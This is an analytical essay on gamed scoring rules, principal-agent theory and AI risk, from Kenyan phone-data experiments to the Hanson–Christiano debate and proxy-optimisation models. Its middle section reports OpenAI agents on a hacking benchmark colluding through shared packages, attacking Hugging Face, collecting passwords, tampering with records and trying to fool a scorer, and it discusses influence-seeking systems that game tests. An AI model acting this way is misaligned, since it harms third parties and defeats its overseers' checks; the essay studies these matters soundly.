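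The comparison has several limitations. In the paper's latest online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they chose targets partly because the two rules differed enough to be worth comparing, and that such targets are probably easier to game than average. The phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so paying everybody the same amount would have raised the error by little more than 1%. The field test also compared only two kinds of rule. It did not include an ordinary Lasso with a heavier penalty, which would also have given people less reason to game.

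The cost model accurately predicted the error of the disclosed robust rule ($4.02, against an actual $4.13) but greatly overestimated that of the disclosed standard rule ($7.78, against an actual $4.64). Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by avoiding rules that invite gaming, which doesn't require knowing the costs exactly.

That would ease the worry that nobody knows c. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to such payments. The costs implied by their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Yet in simulations for income, a rule based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement from using the measured costs. For intelligence, the rule made almost no difference.

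### The case for a flatter rule

Economists who model gamed data agree that people will respond to a published score, but disagree about whether the score should therefore depend less on data that people can game. It need not in Hennessy and Goodhart's simplest case, where everyone exaggerates by the same amount and a lower intercept removes the error. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik assumed instead that people differ in how easily they game and that nobody can see the difference. Their *Muddled Information* (2019) showed that a good record may then belong to a good applicant or to a skilled gamer. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2020) concluded that the designer should commit to a flatter rule, one that depends less on the data people can game.

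A one-variable example shows why. Suppose a lender wants to know each borrower's true quality, x, which averages 0 and has a variance of 1. Half the borrowers cannot falsify their records. The other half can raise theirs by a at a cost of a²/4, so they overstate by twice the published slope, β. The average overstatement is therefore β, and the lender lowers the intercept to allow for it. But this leaves the gamers' predictions too high by β² and everybody else's too low by β². The mean squared error is

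(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term grows as the slope falls below 1, because the score then gives too little weight to true differences between borrowers. The second term is the error caused by gaming. If the lender uses a slope of 1, which was right for clean data, the error is 1, which is no better than ignoring the records and giving everybody the same score.

A lender could respond by re-estimating the slope from the gamed data, publishing the new slope, and repeating. In this example the slope settles at about 0.68, with an error of 0.318. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium because the slope is the best fit to the records people submit, and people can't do better against that slope by submitting different records.

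The lender can reduce the error to 0.289 by announcing a slope of 0.59 and keeping to it. Lowering the slope slightly from 0.68 would barely reduce accuracy if behaviour stayed the same, because 0.68 already fits the data best. But a lower slope leads gamers to exaggerate less, which makes the records more informative.

In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennessy split the error into two parts: the error that would remain if the lender read the submitted records in the best possible way, and the error added by reading them any other way. At 0.68 the parts are 0.318 and 0. At 0.59 they are 0.258 and 0.031. The lender gets better data by deliberately misreading it slightly, and the total error falls from 0.318 to 0.289.

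Once borrowers have filed their records, the lender could reduce the error from 0.289 to 0.258 by raising the slope from 0.59 to 0.74, the best slope for those records. But if borrowers expect the change, they exaggerate for a slope of 0.74 and the error rises to 0.370. Further rounds of estimation bring the slope back to 0.68. The flatter rule therefore works only if the lender can commit to keeping it after seeing the records. This is also a problem for the robust rule in Kenya, since Björkegren and colleagues note that a standard model trained on the data their rule generates may learn a different rule.

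The argument also assumes that ease of gaming is unrelated to how good a borrower is. If good borrowers find gaming easier, an inflated record is a sign of a good borrower, and the best rule may put more weight on it. Björkegren and colleagues give a simulated case in which gaming makes even the standard rule more accurate.

### Several characteristics at once

A designer who scores people on several characteristics can also shift weight from one to another. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) extends Frankel and Kartik's framework to this case. In Ball's model, an intermediary such as a credit bureau combines a person's characteristics into one score, and a lender sees only that score. The most accurate score gives some characteristics less weight than would be right for clean data, to discourage gaming, and gives others more, to keep the score right on average.

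Ball's intermediary also helps with commitment. A lender who sees savings and income separately will be tempted to reweight them after borrowers have acted, and giving the lender only a combined score prevents this. The intermediary would not help if there were only one characteristic, because the lender could undo the flattening by scaling the score back up.

A simulation by Björkegren and colleagues shows how much the weights can shift. The first of three behaviours predicts the outcome very well but is the easiest to fake, and half the people find all three ten times easier to fake than the rest do. Ordinary regression gives the behaviours weights of 3.01, 0.10 and 0.10. Its mean squared error is 0.25 on clean data and about 4,200 once people respond. The robust rule uses weights of 0.29, 0.50 and −0.01 and has an error of 6.86. It relies more on the second behaviour, which is correlated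 with the first and harder to fake.

Retraining on the gamed data fails here. The weight on the first behaviour keeps swinging between high and low, and the error alternates between about 4,200 and 1,500 in the first rounds and between about 8,400 and 1,100 after a thousand rounds. But the robust rule has only modest success. Giving everybody the same score would produce an error of about 10, so the rule loses most of what the first behaviour could have revealed.

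### When a steeper rule works better

Andrea Gamba of the University of Warwick and Christopher Hennessy, Goodhart's co-author, found a case where the advice to flatten is wrong. They consider a lender who uses a published model to set interest rates. Such models often have to be public. Gamba and Hennessy quote the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac on the need to explain scores to consumers in regulated markets. They also quote Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics, who worried that people work so hard on their scores that the scores may no longer mean what they used to.

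In their model a borrower repays with a probability that depends on a + bx, where x is a true characteristic such as the ratio of a company's assets to its debts. The lender charges whatever rate makes the expected return equal the risk-free rate. If p is the predicted probability of repayment, r the risk-free rate and l the share of the loan recovered after a default, the interest rate is

l + (1 + r − l)/p − 1

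With r at 2% and l at 40%, a borrower who raises p from 0.60 to 0.64 saves about 6.5 percentage points of interest, while one who raises it from 0.90 to 0.94 saves about 2.9. So weak borrowers gain more from gaming than strong ones, whereas in Frankel and Kartik's model a better score is worth the same to everyone.

Gamba and Hennessy first show how Goodhart's law appears when a lender publishes the historical coefficients and later estimates the model again. The intercept, the slope or both will have fallen, unless the characteristic has a true slope of zero, in which case nobody has any reason to alter it.

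They then compare two kinds of gaming. In one, people choose how far to exaggerate, and costs are quadratic. In the other, a borrower either adds a fixed amount to the record or leaves it alone, and each borrower has a private cost of adding it. The steeper rule can perform better only in the fixed-amount case.

The earlier example needs only small changes to show why. Suppose the only possible lie adds exactly 1 to the record, so it gains the borrower β, and that private costs are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. If a share s of borrowers lie, the error after adjusting the intercept is

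(1 − β)² + β²s(1 − s)

The muddle, s(1 − s), is worst when half the borrowers lie. It disappears when nobody lies, and equally when everybody does, because every record is then too high by exactly 1 and the lender can subtract the difference. A steeper slope persuades more people to lie, so if most of them already do, it can make the data cleaner. The best slopes with and without commitment are:

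| Highest cost of lying | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | slope 0.81, error 0.194 | slope 0.78, error 0.193 |
| 1.1 | slope 0.85, error 0.149 | slope 1.10, error 0.010 |
| 0.9 | slope 1, error 0 | slope 1, error 0 |

When lying is expensive, the lender should flatten the slope, and commitment hardly matters. When lying is cheap enough, everyone lies at the historical slope of 1, and the lender only needs to lower the intercept. Gamba and Hennessy point out that a lender would find this solution by re-estimating the model once.

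Commitment matters most in the middle row. At a slope of 1, only 91% of borrowers lie, and the 9% who don't make the correction inaccurate. A lender who cannot commit keeps re-estimating and ends up at a slope of 0.85. A lender who can commit sets the slope at 1.10, which is steep enough that everybody lies. A small error remains because this slope is slightly too steep. Here too, once everybody has lied, the lender will be tempted to switch to a slope of 1, which would remove the error completely. But if borrowers expected that, some would stop lying.

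Gamba and Hennessy find the same broad pattern in their model, where the lender maximises the statistical likelihood of the observed defaults. A lender who can commit posts a flatter slope than the true one when the true slope is low, to keep gaming rare, and a steeper one when it is high enough. With quadratic costs, they find that committing makes little difference.

The steep rule works only if nobody can lie by more than the fixed amount. With quadratic costs, people who game easily respond to a steeper slope by exaggerating more than others do, so the differences between people grow instead of cancelling out. The cost that produced Lasso in Hennessy and Goodhart's model also makes everybody alter a record by about the same amount. Some real cases may roughly fit this assumption, such as leaving one debt off an application form, but inflating revenue in company accounts probably doesn't.

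The steep rule also wastes the most effort. In the middle row, borrowers spend an average effort of 0.55 on lying when the slope is 1.10 and about 0.33 when it is 0.85. The lender then subtracts what they gained, so under the steep rule an honest borrower would be scored 1.1 too low. A regulator who cared about either problem might prefer a less accurate score.

### What the Kenyan data can settle

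The experiment supports the idea that differences between people cause much of the damage. When Björkegren and colleagues removed from their model the hidden differences in how easily people could game the rules, it ranked the disclosed rules about as poorly as a model in which nobody changed behaviour. With the differences restored, it ranked them well. However, the researchers monitored the fit of the setting that controls the size of those differences as the experiment went on, so this is not quite an independent test.

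They also did not test the value of commitment in the field, because they never published a rule re-estimated on gamed data. They only simulated repeated retraining, using the measured costs. It came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually performed worse than the model with no retraining.

The average change in behaviour rose roughly in proportion to the payment, though people responded less to deductions. The researchers take this as reasonable support for quadratic costs, which are plausible for texts and calls, since people can send as many extra texts as they like. But fixed-size gaming could produce the same pattern. In the example with evenly spread costs, doubling the slope doubles the share of people who lie, and so doubles the average change. To tell the two apart, one would have to check whether individuals change by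 varying amounts or all by the same amount.

The targets were also things like income and intelligence, which a week of extra phone calls does not change, whereas in lending some behaviour that raises a score may also make repayment more likely. Nobody in the experiment borrowed anything, so there are no defaults to check Gamba and Hennessy's predictions about interest rates against.

### Debts to computer science

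Of these papers, the Kenyan study borrows the most from computer science. Its authors trace their approach partly to the computer scientists Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, who in 2011 built people's responses into the quantity that training minimises, and to the later theory of strategic classification. They added to this work by measuring the responses and testing the resulting rules on real people. Frankel and Kartik's work belongs to the economics of signalling, the study of how people use costly actions to show what they are like, and Ball builds on their work. Gamba and Hennessy say they drew mainly on Frankel and Kartik and on Hennessy's paper with Goodhart, and they cite computer scientists largely to explain how their assumptions differ.

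Björkegren and colleagues write that their quadratic costs fall within the "separable" class in the best-known paper on strategic classification, but Gamba and Hennessy correctly write that this class excludes quadratic costs. A separable cost is a quantity that depends only on the new record minus one that depends only on the old record, or zero if that difference is negative. The quadratic cost (x′ − x)²/2, where x is the old record and x′ the new one, contains the product of x and x′, so it cannot be split this way.

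## Robin Hanson's objection from the study of agency

The models above describe lenders judging strangers who want a loan. Economists also study delegation, in which a principal pays an agent to act for it without seeing everything the agent knows or does. In 2019 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used that research to dispute a prediction that machine learning would let proxies crowd out the goals they stand for.

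### Christiano's prediction

The prediction came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts with the example of persuading a voter called Bob to vote for Alice, which can be done by trying many approaches and keeping whatever works. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier to check than preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction is easier to check than helping them live well.

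Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap, because it tries a huge number of strategies and keeps the ones that score well. Companies would end up maximising profit mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by hiding their failures and putting pressure on citizens, much like the officers in Campbell's example but across a whole society. People would fix the proxies for a while, but eventually the fixes would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would hand that work to machine learning too, which would again optimise a proxy. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer for some time.

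The second half of the essay concerns systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training, because doing well is a good way to gain influence, and it would game any test meant to catch it. If many of these systems failed together, people might be unable to recover. But in the comments, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

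### Agency rents

Hanson's objection rests on a measure that economists call agency rent, which is what an agent earns beyond the amount needed to make the job worth doing. Suppose an owner has a project worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It has an 80% chance of success if the manager works hard and a 40% chance if he coasts. Hard work costs him the equivalent of 10. An owner who could see how hard he worked would pay him 10 for it and keep 70 on average. If she sees only the result, she has to offer a bonus, b, for success that makes hard work worth his while:

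0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, so b ≥ 25

His average pay is then 20, which is 10 more than the work costs him. That 10 is the agency rent, and the owner keeps 60. The table shows how the figures change with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Bonus | Average pay | Rent | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner sees effort | none | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Owner sees only the result | 25 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Abler manager (90% chance if he works) | 20 | 18 | 8 | 72 |
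| Less informative result (60% chance if he coasts) | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

In the last row, the owner would do better to keep 60 by paying no bonus and letting the manager coast. The manager then earns no rent, but the two together still get 10 less than they could have. Hanson uses "agency failure" to mean that the principal gets less than she wants from the agent, whether or not the agent gains.

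The rent in the example exists partly because the manager cannot pay a fine when the project fails. If he could pay a fine of 10, a bonus of 15 would be enough and the rent would disappear. Without fines, competition among applicants doesn't help the owner, because anyone who takes the job for a bonus below 25 won't work hard.

### Hanson's case

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, took Christiano to be predicting agency failures so large that better machines would leave people worse off. He thought it more natural to expect losses to grow in proportion to the work. If every amount in the example doubles, the owner keeps 120 and the manager's rent is 20, so both gain. If AI did far more, imperfect delegation would cause larger losses, but people would still be better off.

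He also argued that intelligence is not what makes delegation difficult. Economists have traced the difficulty to hidden information and hidden actions, to noisy results, to impatience and fear of risk, to agents with few substitutes and to agents who can coordinate. They usually assume that the agent is perfectly rational, which Hanson equates with being infinitely smart, and still find modest rents. The manager above already knows exactly when coasting pays, and all he gets for it is 10. Making him better at the job raises the owner's income and slightly lowers his rent. (Hanson's list of difficulties also includes principals who can threaten more extreme outcomes, which is odd, since the threat of a fine helps the owner here.)

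Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs ministers to run the kingdom. He wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average when the available ministers become cleverer, and he suspected that the child does better.

Hanson left open the possibility that AI is a special case, but said that anyone who thinks so has to argue for it, given how much research on agency already exists. He counted 234,000 papers on Google Scholar that use the term "principal-agent". He added that even if the problem were severe, that would not justify trying to solve it long before anyone knew the details, and compared this to worrying about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. That last argument is now dated, because people use AI agents every day and can study them.

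### Kings without courts

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied with examples of real monarchs. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong's third example, the Guangxu Emperor of China, is weaker because he was an adult when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest.

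Armstrong argued that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. Economists mostly study settings in which courts and rivals prevent this, so the modest losses they find depend on the assumption that somebody can enforce the contract. The economics of agency does not show whether anybody could detect and punish abuses by a powerful AI.

The deposed kings are poor evidence about intelligence. Showing that clever ministers are more dangerous to child rulers would require comparing how often children and adults lost their thrones, and Armstrong himself noted that plenty of adult rulers were also deposed. Hanson answered that a few examples are hardly evidence about the average. But the kings do support the claim about enforcement, since no court in England could have made Richard give the crown back.

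Christiano's own reply to the child monarch was that competition makes the child worse off when the king next door gets much cleverer advisers, because keeping up means deferring to ministers whose decisions the child can't follow. Hanson asked for a model in which two competitors both lose when the pool of agents improves.

They also disagreed about how to represent intelligence. Christiano said economists would normally treat a smarter agent as a better-informed one, because an owner who cannot work something out is in much the same position as one who was never told. In the example, that would move the owner towards the bottom row of the table. Hanson replied that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, mainly information about the agent's ability and effort, and that he saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have more of that information.

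Another commenter noticed that the standard models assume that the principal is rational too. A rational principal never accepts an arrangement that she expects to leave her worse off than not delegating, so the models cannot produce the outcome Christiano fears. This seems to be the most damaging reply to Hanson, because it means the modest losses in the models follow partly from their assumptions.

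### What the economists told Carlier and Davidson

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research and consulted economists who work on it. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), they concluded that the research offers little evidence for either side.

One reason is that hardly anybody has modelled a principal who is less capable than the agent. Hanson had said that such models exist and do not show huge extra rents. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found two such papers. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could model a limited principal, but that their questions have rarely required one. Economists more often study a clever company that exploits a customer's mistakes.

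Carlier and Davidson also found the results brittle. They quote the textbook *Contract Theory* on how few general conclusions economists can draw about even the basic problem of hidden effort. Economists get precise answers by adding assumptions about a particular job, and those answers may not hold for a different job. In the table above, for example, changing one probability from 40% to 60% triples the rent and makes it no longer worth paying.

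A further difficulty is that the owner in nearly all these models knows everything the agent could do, even if she can't see which action the agent picks. Suppose the manager finds a way to make a failed project look like a success, at a cost to himself of 5. He collects the bonus of 25 and gains 20, twice what honest work would bring him. The owner expects to keep 60 and instead loses 25. Daniel Garrett, another microeconomist, told Carlier and Davidson that anyone can write down a model like this, and that economists may give it little attention because the conclusion is so immediate. He warned against reading their silence as proof that such things cannot happen. (Economists do have models of agents who serve a measure at the expense of unmeasured parts of the job, and of contracts that leave things out.)

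This reply suits sudden disasters better than the slow decline Christiano described. Carlier and Davidson applied it to scenarios in which a system takes a catastrophic action that its designers never thought of, and they doubted that a model would help. Whoever writes the model has to decide in advance what the designers overlook, which is the point in dispute.

They gave less weight to Armstrong's point about enforcement. If people could not enforce contracts with AIs, they argued, people would soon notice and stop using the AIs. A reader objected that people might notice too late, or might find AI useful enough to put up with the losses. Another pointed out that people direct an AI by training it, so the nearest thing to a contract is whatever the training leads it to pursue. On that view, enforcement is easy but writing the right contract is hard.

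### Ordinary rents

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether he expected enormous agency rents. He said no, and argued that ordinary rents are enough to make AI systems collectively richer and so create a new competitor for people. He compared this to the rise of China, which he thinks makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. But people also care about their share of influence over the future, which would shrink.

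The size of the rent matters less here than whether an AI system can keep what it earns. Suppose each year AI agents earn rents of 10 and people keep 60, as in the example. If both save everything, the AIs' share of new wealth stays at a seventh. If the AIs save everything and people save a tenth, the AIs save 10 a year and people only 6, so the AIs eventually own most of the accumulated wealth, even though people are richer than they would have been without them.

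It is not clear that AI agents can earn rents. Carlier and Davidson note that some systems stop running when their task ends, which limits what they can carry forward. Hanson and Christiano agree that most of the income from AI could go to its owners, and that only the rents would make the AIs themselves rich. Carlier and Davidson suggest slaves who earned rents as a historical parallel. They say rents rise when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and may fall when principals can choose among many agents, which should be easy with software that anyone can copy. When the researcher Wei Dai asked why competition would not eliminate the rents, they changed their claim that agents "will get some rents" to say that agents could.

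Christiano's answer meets Hanson's objection but narrows the original claim. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, since an essay about proxies diverging from the goals they stand for, in which people get richer "for a while", does seem to predict that things get worse. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on their draft, had read the essay the same way and offered the counterexample that societies have used more proxies since the Industrial Revolution, and optimised them harder, while life has mostly improved.

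### The burden of argument

Hanson replied that he had never called the research strong evidence against Christiano, only said that the burden of proof lay with people who think AI is radically different. He considered the complaint about brittle models generic, since critics can say of any theory that its assumptions are unproven and its conclusions sensitive to them. He also pointed out that owners in ordinary working life often overlook what an agent might do. In his view, either AI involves oversights of a quite different kind or scale, or models of such oversights would be a useful addition to economics and somebody should write them.

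Carlier and Davidson agreed with Hanson that the more sudden scenarios imply oversights on an unusual scale, and that this counts against those scenarios, but they thought such oversights would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and very large gap in intelligence. The disagreement is then about whether such a gap will appear, which agency theory cannot settle.

Hanson's demand seems fair for ordinary delegation, where the principal roughly understands the job. It is less fair when she doesn't, because a model that assumes she understands the job gives no reason to expect modest losses in that case. Some researchers have since adopted the principal-agent framework without his reassurance that losses will be modest. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to systems that secretly pursue goals of their own, and traces recent terms such as "deferred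 subversion" to existing ideas in economics. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Kolt combines the economic theory with the law of agency.

### OpenAI's agents and their scorer

The first experiments on the question were small. In *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), which came up in the comments on Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson gave two OpenAI models a simple online shopping task and found that both overrode the objectives of the person they were working for. A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. By the benchmark's own estimate, 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way.

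METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages through a shared store of software packages. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the right flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool this check. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. OpenAI had never switched on this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

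Much of this fits Hanson's account. He lists the ability to coordinate among the things that make agency problems harder, and these agents coordinated so well that some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. An economist who knew nothing about AI could also have predicted cheating from the incentives. An agent with an impossible task gained nothing by being honest about it, like a manager with a hopeless project and an easy way to fake success.

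The case also has features that the standard models leave out. Hugging Face had not hired the agents, so any losses it suffered fall outside agency rents, which count only what the principal loses. The agents did not simply misunderstand their instructions, because they understood that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI had records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, but there was too much for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time. Here an owner who could look at everything was not much better off than one who couldn't, which supports Christiano's view that a less capable principal resembles a less informed one.

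There is less evidence for his broader prediction. These agents pursued a measurable target at the expense of what its designers wanted, as in the first half of his essay, but wanting a pass mark is different from seeking lasting influence. They collected passwords and access to other computers mainly to pass. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents tampered with the records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, but the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer.

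The incident also does not show that smarter agents are worse agents. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and the investigators had no weaker model to compare it with under the same conditions. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The coding tests that Rogero collected gave conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more, so Hanson's central claim remains open.

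Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, drew a much stronger conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier. A commenter asked how a takeover would happen, and thought that most of the possible mechanisms would not be available within six months. Cotra's estimate is a judgement about the pace of change, and agency theory offers no way to check it.

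OpenAI's remedy is to change the agents' incentives. According to its account, quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, it is making more use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward agents for correctly identifying a broken task or stopping safely. Rewarding a report that a task is impossible is difficult. In the earlier example, the owner would have to pay 20 for such a report to match the gain from faking success, but the manager would then call every project hopeless, since honest work gains him only 10. The grader therefore has to distinguish true reports from false ones. It also has to withstand gaming. The agents in July spent several days trying to deceive a check on how they had obtained their flags.

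## Contract theory applied to badly specified objectives

Robin Hanson's objection drew on models in which an agent has one task and either works at it or coasts. Most jobs have several parts, and some are much easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how this affects incentive pay. AI researchers have since used their result, along with work by other economists and by lawyers on why contracts have gaps, to explain reward hacking.

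### One bonus and two tasks

The 1991 paper opens with an American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test.

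Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test measures perfectly, and t₂ into thinking skills, which nobody can measure. Her cost of effort is

½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁t₂ − 3(t₁ + t₂)

The last term means that she likes teaching up to a point, so she does some of it on a fixed salary. The term with k links the two tasks. When k is positive, more work on one makes extra work on the other more tiring. If she earns a bonus of α for each unit of basic skills, she works until an extra unit costs her α on the first task and nothing on the second:

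t₁ + k·t₂ − 3 = α and t₂ + k·t₁ − 3 = 0

With k = ½, she puts 2 units into each task when there is no bonus. The table shows the effect of a bonus. The last two columns give the value of her teaching minus her cost of effort, when a unit of basic skills is worth 1 and a unit of thinking skills is worth either 1 or 2. They leave out pay because it only moves money from the school to the teacher.

| Bonus | Basic skills | Thinking skills | Net value if thinking is worth 1 | Net value if thinking is worth 2 |
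|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 12.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 10.17 | 11.83 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 10.00 | 11.33 |

If basic and thinking skills are equally valuable, the best bonus is half the value of a unit of basic skills, and a bonus of 1 is no better than none. If thinking skills are worth twice as much, the school gets 6 units of teaching value whatever it pays, so a bonus tires the teacher without increasing that value.

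With a perfect test, the best bonus in this example is b₁ − k·b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the values of the two skills. Errors in the test and the teacher's dislike of risk lower it. If thinking skills were worth 3, the formula would give −0.5, a fine for good results. But a teacher could avoid the fine by getting pupils to fail, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when people can freely lower a measure, it may be best to offer no incentive. If teaching basic skills instead makes it easier to teach thinking (k = −½), the best bonus is 1.5, more than basic skills are worth on their own.

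Much of the paper covers the extreme case in which the agent cares only about total effort. Any bonus for one task then draws all the effort away from the others. This could explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely penalise delay, though delays are common and easy to observe. A bonus for punctuality would draw the builder away from courtesy and attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those, the best contract is a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This holds only if the builder will do some decent work without a bonus.

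Nobody in these examples falsifies anything, unlike the borrowers in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. The test still measures basic skills just as well, but it becomes a worse guide to overall teaching quality because the bonus changes how much pupils learn to think while learning basic skills.

### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, brought this result to AI researchers as part of a larger argument. Economists call a contract complete if it states what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts almost never do this. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

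Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training, has gaps for much the same reasons as a contract does. Designers cannot think of every circumstance, and covering those they do think of takes effort. Reward functions also omit things that no current technique can teach, much as contracts omit things that no court could verify. They conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them.

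Designers can weaken the reward for the measurable part of a task when other parts are hard to measure. They can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is much harder. If the reward for arriving quickly is too strong, the car will probably stop making room for them. The economics of ownership suggests another approach. When profit depends mostly on an agent's decisions that a contract doesn't cover, the best solution may be to sell the agent the firm. Similarly, a social network might reward its photo-tagging software for the network's growth and for avoiding bad publicity as well as for correct tags. Google's software once tagged black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all these measures. These broader rewards are also proxies, though, and a system could learn to suppress complaints.

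The paper mainly argues that courts and customs fill the gaps in people's written contracts. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and a vase later appears in its path. If its reward covers only boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes walks around the vase, because she expects to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it.

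Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn and to count that against an action, rather than have designers write a rule about vases into the robot. Breaking a vase may be right if the boxes the robot is moving hold medical equipment for trauma patients, but wrong if those patients believe the vase is sacred.

Understanding implied terms and giving them enough weight are separate abilities. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face understood the implied terms well enough but did not give them enough weight to stop. Language models learn a great deal about customs from human writing, so the second ability now looks harder to supply.

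*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2018 argument "mostly a conceptual framework", which seems fair because that argument identifies the problem and suggests where to look for answers, but doesn't show how much harm a gap between the stated and intended objectives does.

### When serving part of a goal does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that optimizes an incomplete version of a person's objective. The state of the world is a list of attributes, and the person's utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

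Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Suppose the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6 and cannot fall below zero, and that the system treats the first two alike and the last two alike.

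| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its highest | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and utility rise together. After the third row, the robot keeps trading diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, but each trade now lowers utility.

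The paper proves that if the process converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. Utility does not necessarily fall as a result. If all four attributes had started at 2, it would have risen from 8 to 14.1.

The main theorem gives conditions under which harm is certain. For every level of utility, the set of states that reach at least that level within the available resources, ignoring the floors, must be compact, which roughly means bounded. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that either needs too many resources or has low utility. If this condition holds and some omitted attribute has a low enough floor, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any chosen level. The usual reason for the condition to hold is diminishing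 returns, since each further unit of a favoured attribute then adds less utility or uses more resources.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a smaller example of what the floor does. Utility is the sum of two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. With both floors at 0, a robot that maximises happiness ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would lower it that far to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and utility would drop from 4.25 to about −5.7. The condition fails in another of Neth's examples, where utility is x + 2y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 5. There, a robot that maximises y alone reaches the best possible state wherever the floors are.

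Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer three remedies:

- The robot leaves every omitted attribute as it found it. In the recommendation example, utility then rises to 19.5 and stays there. But it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.
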